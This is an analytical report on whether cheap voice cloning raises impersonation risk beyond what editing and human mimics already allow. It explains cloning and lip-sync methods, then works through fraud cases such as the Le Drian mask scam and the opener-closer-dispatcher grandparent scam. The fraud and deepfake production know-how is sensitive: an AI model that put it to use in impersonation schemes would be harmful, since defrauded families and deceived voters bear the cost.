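# Does cheaper voice cloning raise the risk of fake video when basic editing can already impersonate people?

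## How fake speech and fake video are made

Voice cloning uses a machine-learning model to produce new speech that sounds like a particular person, from a sample of that person's voice. In a video posted online in April 2018, Barack Obama appeared to use an obscenity about Donald Trump. The actor Jordan Peele had imitated Obama's voice, without any cloning, and software moved Obama's lips to match. If a mimic could already do this in 2018, how much danger does a cheap tool add by removing the need for one?

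People had watched the Obama clip more than 4.8 million times by that September, according to Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018). The clip does not fit neatly under either of the two usual terms, deepfake and cheapfake. A deepfake is a false recording of a real person, in sound, image or video, made with machine learning. A cheapfake is a misleading recording made without it, by cutting, slowing, splicing, relabelling or staging. Paris and Donovan coined the second term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* to make the point that successful deception never required advanced software. Their definition of a deepfake covers only video, though the word now commonly includes sound alone. The Obama clip is a deepfake only because of its picture, since a man imitated Obama's voice for the soundtrack.

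### Fakes that need no machine learning

The simplest way to change what somebody said is to cut up a real recording and join the pieces differently. Removing a "not" can be enough, and a clean cut between two stretches of genuine speech leaves little for software to detect. In *A New Approach to Voice Authenticity*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2024) classified the ways of altering a voice recording and trained four detection models to recognise them. On clips of about four seconds, one model detected splices reliably. The other three did very badly on splices but much better on synthetic speech.

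Someone who splices recordings can use only words the target has already spoken, in the tone the target used, and in video the joins are visible. A website called talkobamato.me built new sentences out of single-word clips of Obama. *Synthesizing Obama* (Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) describes the results as fun but distracting, because the background, pose and tone jump from one word to the next.

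Changing the speed takes even less work. Software can slow speech without lowering its pitch, so that a sober speaker sounds drunk or confused, as in a notorious clip of Nancy Pelosi. Relabelling changes only the caption, for example to present old footage as a riot happening today. Neither method adds words that the target didn't say.

A mimic can say anything in the target's voice, and can also answer questions. But somebody has to find a mimic who can imitate that particular target, and video also requires a matching face. For that reason, Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) lists hired lookalike actors among the cheap methods.

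### Faces, lips and where the voice comes from

Face swapping puts one person's face on another person's body. Editors can do it by hand through rotoscoping, which means cutting a face out of one clip frame by frame and laying it over another. A machine-learning model automates the work once it has enough pictures of both people. The first widely known amateur examples appeared in November 2017, according to *Deepfakes and cheap fakes*, after which apps such as FakeApp let people use the method without knowing how to program. A face swap does not change the soundtrack, so the audience still hears whoever performed the scene.

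Lip-sync video works the other way round. It starts from real footage of the target and alters only the mouth, to match a separate soundtrack. Suwajanakorn and colleagues, at the University of Washington, built the best-known early system on 17 hours of Obama's weekly addresses:

1. A neural network takes in the audio in very short slices and puts out, for each video frame, the position of 18 points around the lips.
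2. A second stage generates the lips, teeth and chin to fit those points.
3. The software blends this new mouth into an ordinary clip of Obama, after adjusting the timing so that the head stops moving when the speech pauses.

The network also needs a delay of a fifth of a second, because people open their mouths before the sound comes out. The words all come from the soundtrack, which the system uses to generate the mouth movements. The rest of the frame is stock footage.

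The Washington team used only recordings of things Obama had really said on other occasions. "You can't just take anyone's voice and turn it into an Obama video," Steven Seitz told the University of Washington (2017) news office. About three years later, *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues, 2020) removed that restriction with Wav2Lip, which can match any face in ordinary footage to any speech, including synthetic voices. Viewers can notice lips that are out of sync for as little as a twentieth of a second, so the Wav2Lip team trained a separate network to spot mismatches, which it did with 91 percent accuracy. They then used that network to penalise the video generator for every mismatch during training. People preferred the output to that of older methods and to unsynced video more than 90 percent of the time. The team also released the code.

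A free tool has been able to animate a speaker's lips since 2020, but it supplies no sound. A convincing video of a named person speaking also needs a convincing voice, and the maker has few ways to get one: reuse an old recording, whole or spliced; find a mimic, as with the Obama clip; or clone the voice. Voice cloning can therefore affect the risk of fake video even though it produces only sound.

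### How a voice is cloned

Text-to-speech cloning turns typed words into speech in the target's voice. In the version that is easiest to follow, Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google chained three neural networks together (*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, 2018).

The first network, a speaker encoder, converts a few seconds of the target's speech into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that represents the voice but not the words. Training used 36 million short utterances from 18,000 people and adjusted the network until clips of the same speaker gave similar lists and clips of different speakers gave dissimilar ones. The second network uses the typed text and the embedding to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has at each frequency over time. The third turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. The target doesn't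 need to have said any of the words, and imitating a new target requires only a new clip, not retraining.

In 2018 cloned voices were recognisable but rough. Listeners scored how alike two voices were on a scale from 1 to 5. On the cleaner of the two test sets, two real recordings of the same person scored 4.67, while clones of people new to the system scored 3.28. Jia and colleagues reported that the clones were easy to tell from real voices.

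Later systems use techniques from the language models behind chatbots. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), at Microsoft, converted 60,000 hours of English speech into sequences of discrete codes and trained a model called VALL-E to predict them, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. A user supplies three seconds of the target's speech and a new text, and the model continues from the recording, speaking the text in the same voice.

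Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. Someone records the line, and a model changes the speaker's voice into the target's while keeping the words and much of the delivery. This is also voice cloning, because it needs a sample of the target's voice and produces speech that the target never spoke. It suits someone who can deliver a line convincingly but cannot imitate the target's voice.

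Current systems also need only about three seconds of sample audio. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that clone a voice from a three-second clip and speak ten languages. They begin to produce sound about a tenth of a second after receiving text, fast enough for live conversation. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and Alibaba can neither monitor their use nor withdraw them. The sample does not have to be clean. In tests on noisy and echoing real-world recordings, the later system in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) scored 76 and 74 percent on an automatic measure of likeness to the target, compared with 66 and 63 percent for Qwen3-TTS.

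Researchers disagree more about how good the clones sound. Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, wrote that voice cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold", with natural pauses and even breathing noise. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, tested a similar claim. They played listeners a real recording from a meeting and a clone speaking the same words, and asked which was real. Guessing would pick the clone half the time. Listeners mistook Qwen3-TTS's clones for the real recording in 27 percent of rounds with one cloning mode and 36 percent with the other. They picked the clones from three other open systems in at most 9 percent of rounds. The clones reproduced the voice but lacked the background sounds and the breathing, and they kept too steady a pace.

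That falls short of indistinguishable. But the panel had only three listeners, and they heard the genuine clip alongside the fake, which makes a clone much easier to detect than in a phone call or a social media post, where there is nothing to compare it with. Lyu was writing about such everyday situations, and about the whole field, including commercial tools. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, except over breathing, where the listeners' evidence is stronger than Lyu's assertion.

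### Generators that make picture and sound together

The newest method generates video and audio together, so speech and lip movements already match. Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, both from 2025, generate both from a written description. Systems of this kind start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. *Découpage* (2026) explains that Veo 3 removes noise from the picture and sound at the same time. The SII-OpenMOSS Team's *MOVA* (2026) offers an open version that turns a still image and some text into a clip with lip-synced speech.

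Impersonating someone with a joint generator still mostly depends on a voice from elsewhere, because the basic form of the generator offers no control over whose voice comes out (Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026, *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*). A user can ask for a deep male voice but can't choose whose it is. If the user starts from a photograph of a senator, the senator in the video will probably have someone else's voice.

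Developers have been closing that gap by building voice cloning into joint generators. In January, Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented *MM-Sonate*, which they call the first joint generator able to clone a voice from a reference clip. Its method closely resembles Google's from 2018: a speaker encoder turns the clip into an embedding, and the model adds that embedding to its representation of each speech sound in the script. By August, Mikheev and colleagues had added cloning to an existing generator with a single small layer and comparatively brief retraining, using reference clips of one to four seconds. On automatic measures, its voices were closer to the target than those of five competing systems, including Qwen3-TTS, but it got more words wrong, with an error rate of nearly 6 percent against under 1 percent for Qwen3-TTS. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), from October, lists voice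 cloning among the tasks a joint generator can take on.

### Why early 2023 is the dividing line

The public first saw something like voice cloning in November 2016, when Adobe demonstrated a research project called VoCo. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) reported that VoCo needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech before a user could type words for that person to say. VoCo is a borderline case because its developer told fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* that the demonstration did not use deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind every later system. It was also less finished than the coverage suggested, as Princeton University's *Technology edits voices like text* said the researchers were still working towards whole sentences.

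A year later, copying a voice took only a one-minute sample. The Canadian start-up Lyrebird demonstrated its system with a made-up conversation about the company between Trump, Obama and Hillary Clinton, which Scientific American covered. It then opened a service that let anyone copy their own voice, according to New Scientist's *Baidu can clone your voice after hearing just a minute of audio* (2018). The Washington lip-sync system and the first amateur face swaps appeared in the same year as Lyrebird's demonstration. Later phone apps include Reface, which puts a user's face into existing clips, and Wombo, which makes a portrait appear to sing, according to Ajder and Glick's *Deepfake Tools of the Trade*.

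The start-up ElevenLabs released a test version of its voice generator on 23 January 2023, as Futurism's *Series of Un4Chanate Events* recounts. According to ForkLog, any registered user could clone a voice by uploading a sample of a little over a minute. Within about a week, users of the forum 4chan were posting racist rants in the voices of Emma Watson and Joe Rogan. Vice remarked on the quality of the voices and how easily people seemed to have made them. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reported that ElevenLabs called it a "crazy weekend". Microsoft's paper on VALL-E, which clones a voice from a three-second sample, came out the same month.

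Early 2023 is the best single date for separating the периods before and after good voice cloning, because that is when a tool that was both good and easy to use became available to the general public. This report uses "before" and "after" relative to that date.

Some fakes from before January 2023 may contain cloned voices, since Lyrebird, Baidu and iSpeech were already selling voice cloning in 2018, as Fortune reported at the time. Early fakes from after that date reflect a weaker tool than people have now, because ElevenLabs was then far less capable than a free model that needs three seconds of speech and can hold a conversation. Both problems would make the effect of cloning look smaller than it is in a before-and-after comparison. But video generators improved greatly over the same years, and they could account for as much of a rise in fakes since 2023 as voice cloning does.

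## The argument that cheap voice cloning adds little, premise by premise

People who doubt that voice cloning is very dangerous can accept that the clones are now good. Their point is that impostors never needed them. The makers of the Obama video used a mimic, and whoever slowed down the Pelosi clip used ordinary software. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Editing software and human impersonators can already produce convincing fakes of real people.
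2. People who want to deceive others can already use those means, so a lower price leads to few extra attempts.
3. A cloned voice makes each attempt only slightly more likely to succeed.
4. Existing defences, together with people's habit of doubting what they see and hear, absorb most of the increase that remains.

If all four are true, cheap voice cloning adds little harm. People often attach a practical step to that conclusion:

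5. A small addition to harm is acceptable, so a developer may release the tool.

Evidence can support or refute the four premises. The step from "small" to "acceptable" is a value judgement, and someone could accept everything before it and still reject that step, for example because the tool brings too little benefit.

Premise 1 is the easiest to grant, but it proves little by itself because it concerns only what people can do, while harm depends on how often they do it and how often it works. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that AI companies mostly ask whether a model could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that is. Concluding that cloning is harmless because older fakes were possible makes the same mistake in reverse. The argument therefore depends much more on the claims about attempts and success rates.

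### Who makes the argument

The comparison with Photoshop goes back to the early days of commercial voice cloning. When Lyrebird demonstrated its system in April 2017, Alexandre de Brébisson, one of its developers, told TechCrunch that releasing it was "similar to what Photoshop did". *Lyrebird is a voice mimic for the fake news era* (Lomas, 2017) reported that the company admitted in its ethics statement that the technology could enable fraud and mislead diplomats, but claimed that a public release would ensure "no such risks" because everyone would learn that voices can be copied. Scientific American made a milder comparison: people had learned not to trust photographs completely, and might have to learn the same about speech. This is an early form of premise 4. The promise of no risk was never plausible, since Photoshop did not end deception with photographs.

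Techdirt's *Deep Fakes* extended the comparison to video and added older examples, including the comedian Will Rogers's impersonation of President Truman. Rogers actually imitated Calvin Coolidge on the radio, and he died ten years before Truman took office. The corrected example still supports the point, because it shows that a mimic in the 1920s could already make a president seem to say things he hadn't said.

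James Betker, who built an open-weight voice-cloning program at home, made a different version of the argument. In his notes to *TorToiSe* (2022), he reasoned that if "a tinkerer with a BS in computer science" could build it on a computer worth about 15,000 dollars, any motivated corporation or state could too. That is true, but corporations and states could also afford mimics. His reasoning leaves out people who have neither the money nor the skill, and a free download matters most to them. Betker also thought that the program's imitations of public figures would not fool most people, and he withheld the details of its training because a larger version might fool them.

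The fullest recent statements of the argument are about political misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, which covered text, images and audio, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made a case close to all four premises. They noted that Photoshop had long let people make false images look real. They argued that false stories were already plentiful and cheap, and that a small group of eager readers consumed most of them, so more false stories would attract few new readers. Most people would not see better fakes, they argued, because they get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. They also argued that journalists and other institutions had adapted to photography and film and could adapt again.

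In December 2024 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan applied the argument directly to audio and video in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They went through every case in a database of AI use in that year's elections and judged that 39 of the 78 were meant to deceive. They estimated that making something similar to any of those 39 without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, for instance, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One case was an automated phone call that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that its maker could have hired an impersonator about as easily, because the call played a fixed recording. AI also doesn't make it cheaper to get a fake in front of an audience.

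The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed, writing in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that people share political fakes to show which side they are on, so it hardly matters to them whether a fake is true. Simon and Altay returned to the subject in July 2025 with *Don't Panic Yet*, which puts more weight on how hard it is to persuade voters by any means. It cites an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable Americans saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

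*Generative Propaganda* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for a different reason. It argues that influencers and political consultants make their AI use obvious, or use AI to promote someone, because they fear legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If so, quality and price matter less than Simon, Kapoor and their co-authors supposed, and cheaper cloning would add few deceptive fakes as long as the penalties still deter people. That may change, since The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that public objections have become less of a deterrent in the United States, where in January a White House account posted a photograph of a protester altered to darken her skin and show her in tears.

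None of this reasoning applies easily to fraud. A criminal who calls under a false name has no reputation to protect and doesn't need to reach or persuade a mass audience. Among the argument's advocates, Simon and colleagues include identity theft and scams among the other problems that alarm about misinformation might overshadow. Kapoor and Narayanan set scams aside because they have "very different dynamics", in which a more sophisticated fake could be more convincing. So the most careful versions of the argument do not claim that cloning adds little to fraud, and that claim would need separate evidence.

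Even within fraud, premise 1 is truer of some impersonations than of others. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's security software, tried a free cloning tool that runs entirely in a web browser and found the copy of his own voice "pretty plausible". In text/plain's *Attack Technique* (2026), he observed that faking a company has been easy for years, but faking a relative or close friend has become easy only recently. That same afternoon, he had received a call from someone posing as American Express. The caller used a robotic voice like the one on the company's automated line, so the scam didn't require cloning any particular person's voice.

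### Attempts, success rate and loss

A simple formula shows what the four premises have to establish. Over a given period, the expected harm from impersonation is

H = N × p × L

where N is the number of attempts, p is the share that succeed and L is the average loss from each success. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the new tool minus the expected harm in the baseline, the state of affairs used for comparison:

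marginal risk = (N₁ × p₁ × L₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × L₀)

The figures marked 1 are for the world with the tool, and those marked 0 are for the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 fraudulent calls a month in the baseline, 2 percent of the calls succeed, and each success costs the victim 5,000 dollars.

| Case | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success (dollars) | Expected harm (dollars) | Marginal risk (dollars) |
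|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2% | 5,000 | 100,000 | – |
| Attempts and success rate each rise by a twentieth | 1,050 | 2.1% | 5,000 | 110,250 | 10,250 |
| Attempts rise tenfold | 10,000 | 2% | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| Attempts rise tenfold, success rate halves | 10,000 | 1% | 5,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Loss per success rises fivefold | 1,000 | 2% | 25,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
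| All three rise by half | 1,500 | 3% | 7,500 | 337,500 | 237,500 |

The argument holds if all three factors stay close to the baseline, but fails if any one rises a lot without another falling to match. An experiment showing that cloned voices fool people no more often than mimics do would support premise 3, but harm could still multiply if the number of calls rose. Moderate increases also compound, so if all three factors rise by half, harm more than triples.

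The argument holds only if cloning does not increase the loss from each successful impersonation, and none of the premises directly addresses this. Premise 4 is partly relevant, since a bank that recovers a payment reduces the loss. But a finance clerk who believes she has just spoken to her chief executive might approve a larger payment than she would after an email.

The formula also helps show why price could matter more in fraud than in politics. In the invented baseline, each call earns the criminal 100 dollars on average, so hiring a mimic for a few hundred dollars to imitate one particular grandson would lose money, while using a free clone would not. A political campaign that needs a single recording can easily afford the same fee. Criminals do have a cheaper option than a mimic, which is to cry on the phone in their own voice and hope that the grandmother supplies the name. The baseline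 should therefore also include these distress scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble.

Averages can mislead when a tool affects some kinds of deception and not others. It is safer to calculate the harm from distress scams, fraud against companies and other kinds of impersonation separately, and then add the results. Political fakes fit the formula less well, because their harm is not measured in money and one well-timed fake could do more damage than a thousand others.

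### Total risk, uplift and percentages

Marginal risk, the harm a tool adds compared with what would have happened without it, is easy to confuse with total risk, which is all the harm from impersonation by any method. A country could lose billions to impostors with almost no contribution from cloning, if nearly all of them used their own voices and a script. If banks became much better at stopping suspicious payments in the year that cloning spread, total losses might fall even though cloning made them higher than they would otherwise have been. The baseline without cloning may therefore differ a good deal from what happened the year before, and researchers disagree about what that baseline should be.

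Uplift is how much a tool improves what a particular actor can do, compared with their best alternative. Cloning gives almost no uplift to a film studio with a good mimic under contract, but it may give a lot to a teenager with no skills or money. Marginal risk depends on everyone's combined behaviour, including that of people who would never have tried before, so it could be large even if professionals gain little from cloning. A large uplift also need not cause much harm if the people who receive it don't want to deceive anyone. Renée DiResta, who studied online manipulation at Stanford, told Ingram, in *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem*, that AI "decreases the cost, and therefore increases the number of actors". That conflicts with premise 2, although DiResta did not think that volume was the main problem.

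Percentage increases can also mislead. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks, which kill millions of people a year, is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks, which kill a handful. Likewise, if a rare kind of fraud costs a country 1 million dollars a year, a tripling adds 2 million, while a 5 percent rise in a fraud that costs 1 billion adds 50 million. Readers need the underlying amounts to interpret either a headline that cloned-voice scams have tripled or a reassurance that fraud overall has risen by only a few percent.

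### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 colleagues, including Narayanan, set out the best-known method for assessing marginal risk. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. They designed it to measure the risk that open-weight models add beyond that of closed models or older technology, but the steps work for any new tool. They used it to grade seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse. For voice-cloning scams, they chose a 2019 paper by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone.

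| Step | What an analyst should do | What Kapoor and colleagues found in the 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Name the misuse, how it would work and who would do it | A clear threat: financial scams by people with or without machine-learning expertise |
| 2. Existing risk | Describe the harm that people already suffer without the tool | Some account of financial crime, but little on the impact of voice-cloning scams on society |
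| 3. Existing defences | Describe current protections and how well they work | Some discussion of companies' safeguards, but little on whether they work |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Show what the tool adds, given the existing risk and defences | Some discussion of openness, but minimal comparison with closed models or other technologies |
| 5. Ease of defence | Consider how new or improved defences could reduce the added risk | Several measures, such as the timing of a release, but no thorough account of how much they would help |
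| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | State what the assessment takes for granted | Several assumptions, clearly stated |

The missing comparison in step 4 matters most here, because the dispute is about what cloning adds beyond what mimics and editing software can already do. The paper was not unusual, though, since Kapoor and colleagues judged the analysis incomplete in six of the seven studies.

These grades measure how complete an analysis is, not how dangerous the technology is. An incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but it can't show by itself that the new tool has increased the risk. The same standard applies to anyone who claims the increase is small. The argument that "you could already do this with Photoshop" addresses only part of step 2.

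Analysts have done little to fill the gap since. *MimicLM* (2026) describes a model that imitates a voice from a three-second sample. Its statement of risks names fraud as a primary concern and calls the technology "neutral", but does not compare it with older ways of impersonating people. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations of open-weight models still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools. They accept the principle behind the argument about cloning, that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already "cheap and accessible elsewhere". But that condition is stricter than premise 1. For example, a skilled mimic of a particular accountant's daughter may exist, but is neither cheap nor accessible to most criminals.

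Passing such a test would not by itself establish step 5, that a small addition is acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues' method has no way to weigh benefits against added risk, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound over successive releases.

### When an older tool already existed

Kapoor and colleagues also applied all six steps to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite results, even though older tools already existed for both.

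Automated vulnerability detection uses software to search other software for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Hackers had used programs for this for years, including fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of unexpected input until something breaks. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from open models to be low, because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with them, and because defenders could use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. That judgment dates from February 2024 and assumes that defenders would keep better access to the most advanced tools, so it should not be applied to current models.

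Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people made without their consent. They found that open image generators added considerable risk, even though people had long used Photoshop to make such images and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older machine-learning techniques. The existence of an older tool therefore doesn't show that a new one adds little. Users can train an open model further so that it depicts one specific person. Once somebody shares that version, people without expertise find it much easier to use than Photoshop, and many such models run on an ordinary phone or laptop. Users can also easily get around any built-in restrictions. Defences are weak too, because the images can spread through anonymous or encrypted channels.

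The existence of an older tool matters less than who could use it and whether the new tool helps defenders as much as attackers. In both respects, voice cloning looks more like the image generators. It imitates a specific person, it requires almost no skill, and cloning voices does not make a family any safer.

Fraudulent calls are only partly comparable to fake sexual images. A fake sexual image can humiliate its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake, so the harm depends largely on how easy such images are to make. A fraudulent call, however, earns nothing unless the listener believes it. Premise 4 could therefore still support the argument even if cheap cloning leads to many more calls, provided that people and banks become harder to fool at about the same pace. If the number of calls rose tenfold and the loss from each success stayed the same, the success rate would have to fall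 to a tenth of its old level to keep the harm from rising.

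## What editing tools and human impersonators could already do

Premise 1, that editing software and human impersonators can already produce convincing fakes, is clearly true for some fakes and nearly false for others. The usual evidence for it comes from Paris and Donovan, who in September 2019 ranked the known techniques by the skill and equipment they require. The less a technique requires, the more people can use it. The most demanding were face swaps, lip-sync video and voice cloning, which then required machine-learning expertise and a lot of computing power. Next came edits that anyone can make with an ordinary program such as Adobe Premiere Pro, like slowing a clip down. The least demanding techniques, such as hiring a lookalike or putting a false caption on real footage, need no software.

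Fakes that take little skill to make have done serious harm. Paris and Donovan describe a video that people in rural India shared with a false account of what it showed, as evidence for rumours of child kidnapping. The rumours led to violence. Nearly anyone can relabel footage this way, and forensic analysis struggles to catch it because "there are no pixels out of order".

Paris and Donovan concluded that deepfakes were no new threat to democracy. In 2019 they ranked deepfakes as the least publicly accessible way of deceiving people, but that ranking is out of date. Free models have since put voice cloning, one of the techniques at the expensive end, within almost everyone's reach. Video makers also combine techniques from the expensive and cheap ends. TechRound describes a YouTube video about an invented talk-show row between the actor Mark Wahlberg and another guest or host. It consisted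 of one still image and an AI voice reading a script, and it drew 460,000 viewers.

### The slowed Pelosi video

On 22 May 2019, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, told an audience in Washington that Donald Trump's refusal to cooperate with congressional investigations amounted to a cover-up. The same day, a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted a clip of about three minutes from her appearance, in which she seemed to slur her words.

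Someone slowed footage of Nancy Pelosi to about 75 percent of its original speed, according to the analysis in The Washington Post's *Faked Nancy Pelosi videos, slowed to make her appear drunk* (2019). Slowing a recording that much lowers a voice by about five semitones, which listeners would probably notice. The maker seems to have raised the pitch again to hide the change. The Post could not identify the maker.

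Within about a day, the Politics WatchDog copy had 1.4 million views and 32,000 shares. Rudy Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer, tweeted the video and asked what was wrong with Pelosi, then deleted the tweet. Nichols (2019) reported in *After doctored Pelosi video, expert warns of unchecked ‘misinformation campaigns’* that the view count had reached 2.8 million by the following Monday.

YouTube deleted copies of the video as users reposted them. Facebook decided the video broke none of its rules and left it up, but showed it to fewer people and displayed fact-checkers' articles next to it. Twitter declined to comment, and copies remained there two days later, according to Mother Jones' *Facebook has Shown 2.4 Million Users a Doctored Video of Nancy Pelosi* (2019). Facebook also said it was alerting people who had shared the video or were about to, but by then millions had seen it. Mark Zuckerberg,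 Facebook's chief executive, later said that fact-checkers had rated the video false within an hour of seeing it, but that the company's systems had taken more than a day to flag it. He called the delay "an execution mistake", Fox News reported.

In January 2020 Facebook introduced a ban on manipulated video that did not cover the Pelosi video. The rule, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reproduces, applied only to AI-altered video that would mislead an average person about what the subject had said. It also exempted splicing that only removed or reordered words. Facebook confirmed to Reuters (2020) that the Pelosi video would stay up.

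Four years later, Facebook's rules on manipulated video were still strictest about AI and left basic editing mostly alone. Somebody had edited footage of Joe Biden so that he seemed to touch his adult granddaughter's chest inappropriately. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Facebook's parent company Meta, agreed with Meta that the video broke no rule, because its maker hadn't used AI and it showed Biden doing something rather than speaking. But the Board urged Meta to label harmful alterations whatever method people had used.

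None of this shows how many viewers were fooled, because people can watch a video without believing it. Mother Jones noticed that most of the comments Facebook displayed prominently under the video treated it as real, but people who comment on a partisan page aren't typical viewers. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) gives better evidence that crude video can work. In its experiment with 2,085 participants, fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, whether they were made with conventional editing or AI. Text-only fakes did not have this effect.

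The maker of the slowed video could make Pelosi seem drunk, but could not make her announce a resignation or admit to a crime. Another video that Trump tweeted that week, a Fox Business compilation of moments when Pelosi had stumbled over or repeated her words, also made her look unfit without adding a new statement. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nichols that anyone who speaks in public as much as Pelosi does would look just as bad after the same treatment.

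### Hiring or becoming a mimic

Paris and Donovan placed the 2018 Obama clip at the technical end of their range. The lip-sync justifies that, but the voice was an impression by Jordan Peele, who had already played Obama for years on the television sketch show *Key & Peele*. He had a reason to perfect the impression because his audience knew what Obama sounded like. Very few people are famous enough for anyone to work that hard at imitating their voice.

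The Obama clip was a public service announcement, so nobody had to answer questions in Obama's voice. A French gang showed that impostors could also manage live conversations. In 2015 and 2016, its members posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked politicians, executives and religious figures to pay for supposedly secret state operations, such as ransoms for hostages. For video calls, one member sat in a copy of the minister's office wearing a silicone mask of Le Drian.

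The gang contacted more than 150 people by phone or video, and three of them paid, according to AFP. Prosecutors said that the Aga Khan, the spiritual leader of Ismaili Muslims, made five transfers totalling 20 million euros. Three of the payments were frozen, but 7.7 million euros disappeared. The Turkish businessman Inan Kirac allegedly wired more than 47 million dollars, or about 42 million euros, believing it would free two journalists held in Syria. Most reports put the total for all three victims at 55 million euros. That is less than these two men's transfers combined, so it probably leaves out the frozen money.

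In March 2020 a Paris court sentenced Gilbert Chikli to 11 years in prison and a fine of 2 million euros, and Anthony Lasarevitsch to seven years and a fine of 1 million euros, according to Mediapart's *Court jails masterminds of fake French minister fraud scam*. The court gave four other defendants sentences ranging from a suspended 15 months to five years, and acquitted another. That September the appeal court reduced Chikli's term to ten years and left Lasarevitsch's unchanged, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Fraudsters who posed as French minister to steal €55 mil get jail* (2020).

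In the formula for expected harm, the gang's success rate was about 2 percent, and victims lost an average of about 18 million euros per success. That is roughly 350,000 euros for each person the gang contacted, including those who refused. A custom-made mask, a mock office and a mimic are minor expenses by comparison, so cheap cloning would have saved this gang very little.

The quality of the impression is harder to judge. Oddity Central's *Scammers Use Silicone Mask to Impersonate French Minister, Swindle $90 Million* describes the voice on the phone as "almost" perfect, but the site specializes in curiosities, and its headline figure is well above the one that emerged in court. According to a BBC report relayed by Mediapart, the fake was apparently more believable because Le Drian was not especially well known outside France. A victim who has rarely heard the minister speak has little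 to compare the caller with. The case therefore proves that an impostor can sustain a false identity on a video call, but it is weaker evidence that a mimic could fool someone who knows the real voice well.

Criminals were posing as company bosses long before anyone could clone a voice cheaply. A French court had already sentenced Chikli in his absence to seven years for "fake CEO" scams in 2005 and 2006, Modern Ghana reported. Separately, Israeli police arrested three men accused of taking 8 million euros from a businessman by posing as Le Drian, again with a replica of his office, according to Mediapart. When Chikli and Lasarevitsch were found in Ukraine in 2017, they had a mask of Prince Albert II of Monaco, and the authorities suspected a new scheme, according to DW's *France* (2020). A gang can use masks to impersonate a minister or a prince because photographs and speeches are easy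 to find.

### Calls that need no matching voice

Most people have no public recordings to edit and no one who can mimic them, but distress scams have long worked without either by getting the victim to guess who is calling. A man writing for Narratively describes a call his grandmother received the day before she turned 91. The caller said he was her favourite grandson and asked whether she knew who it was. She suggested Robert, and he said yes. She spent six hours driving between grocery stores to wire money, and lost 3,000 dollars.

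According to the City of Albuquerque's *Grandparent Scams*, callers also blame crying or a broken nose if the voice sounds wrong, and they ask the victim to keep the call secret, which stops her from checking with the rest of the family. One convicted scammer, who took part in a scheme run from Canada, told CBS News that he could sometimes make $10,000 in a day.

Larger operations split the work among specialists. In April 2024 US prosecutors announced charges against 16 people over call centres in the Dominican Republic, and U.S. Department of Justice's *Sixteen Defendants Charged in Connection with Transnational “Grandparent Scam”* sets out how they believe the scheme worked:

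1. An "opener" calls an elderly American and poses as a child, grandchild or other close relative who has had a car accident and is under arrest. Software makes the call appear to come from inside the United States.
2. A "closer" takes over as a defence lawyer, police officer or court official, and persuades the victim to hand over thousands of dollars in cash.
3. A "dispatcher" sends a courier to the victim's home to collect the money, often under a false name and with a fake receipt.

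The handover from opener to closer matters for the comparison with cloning because it limits how much voice imitation the scam needs. The victim has never heard the supposed lawyer, so the closer doesn't have to imitate a particular voice. The opener has to pass as a relative only for the first part of the scam, while the victim is frightened.

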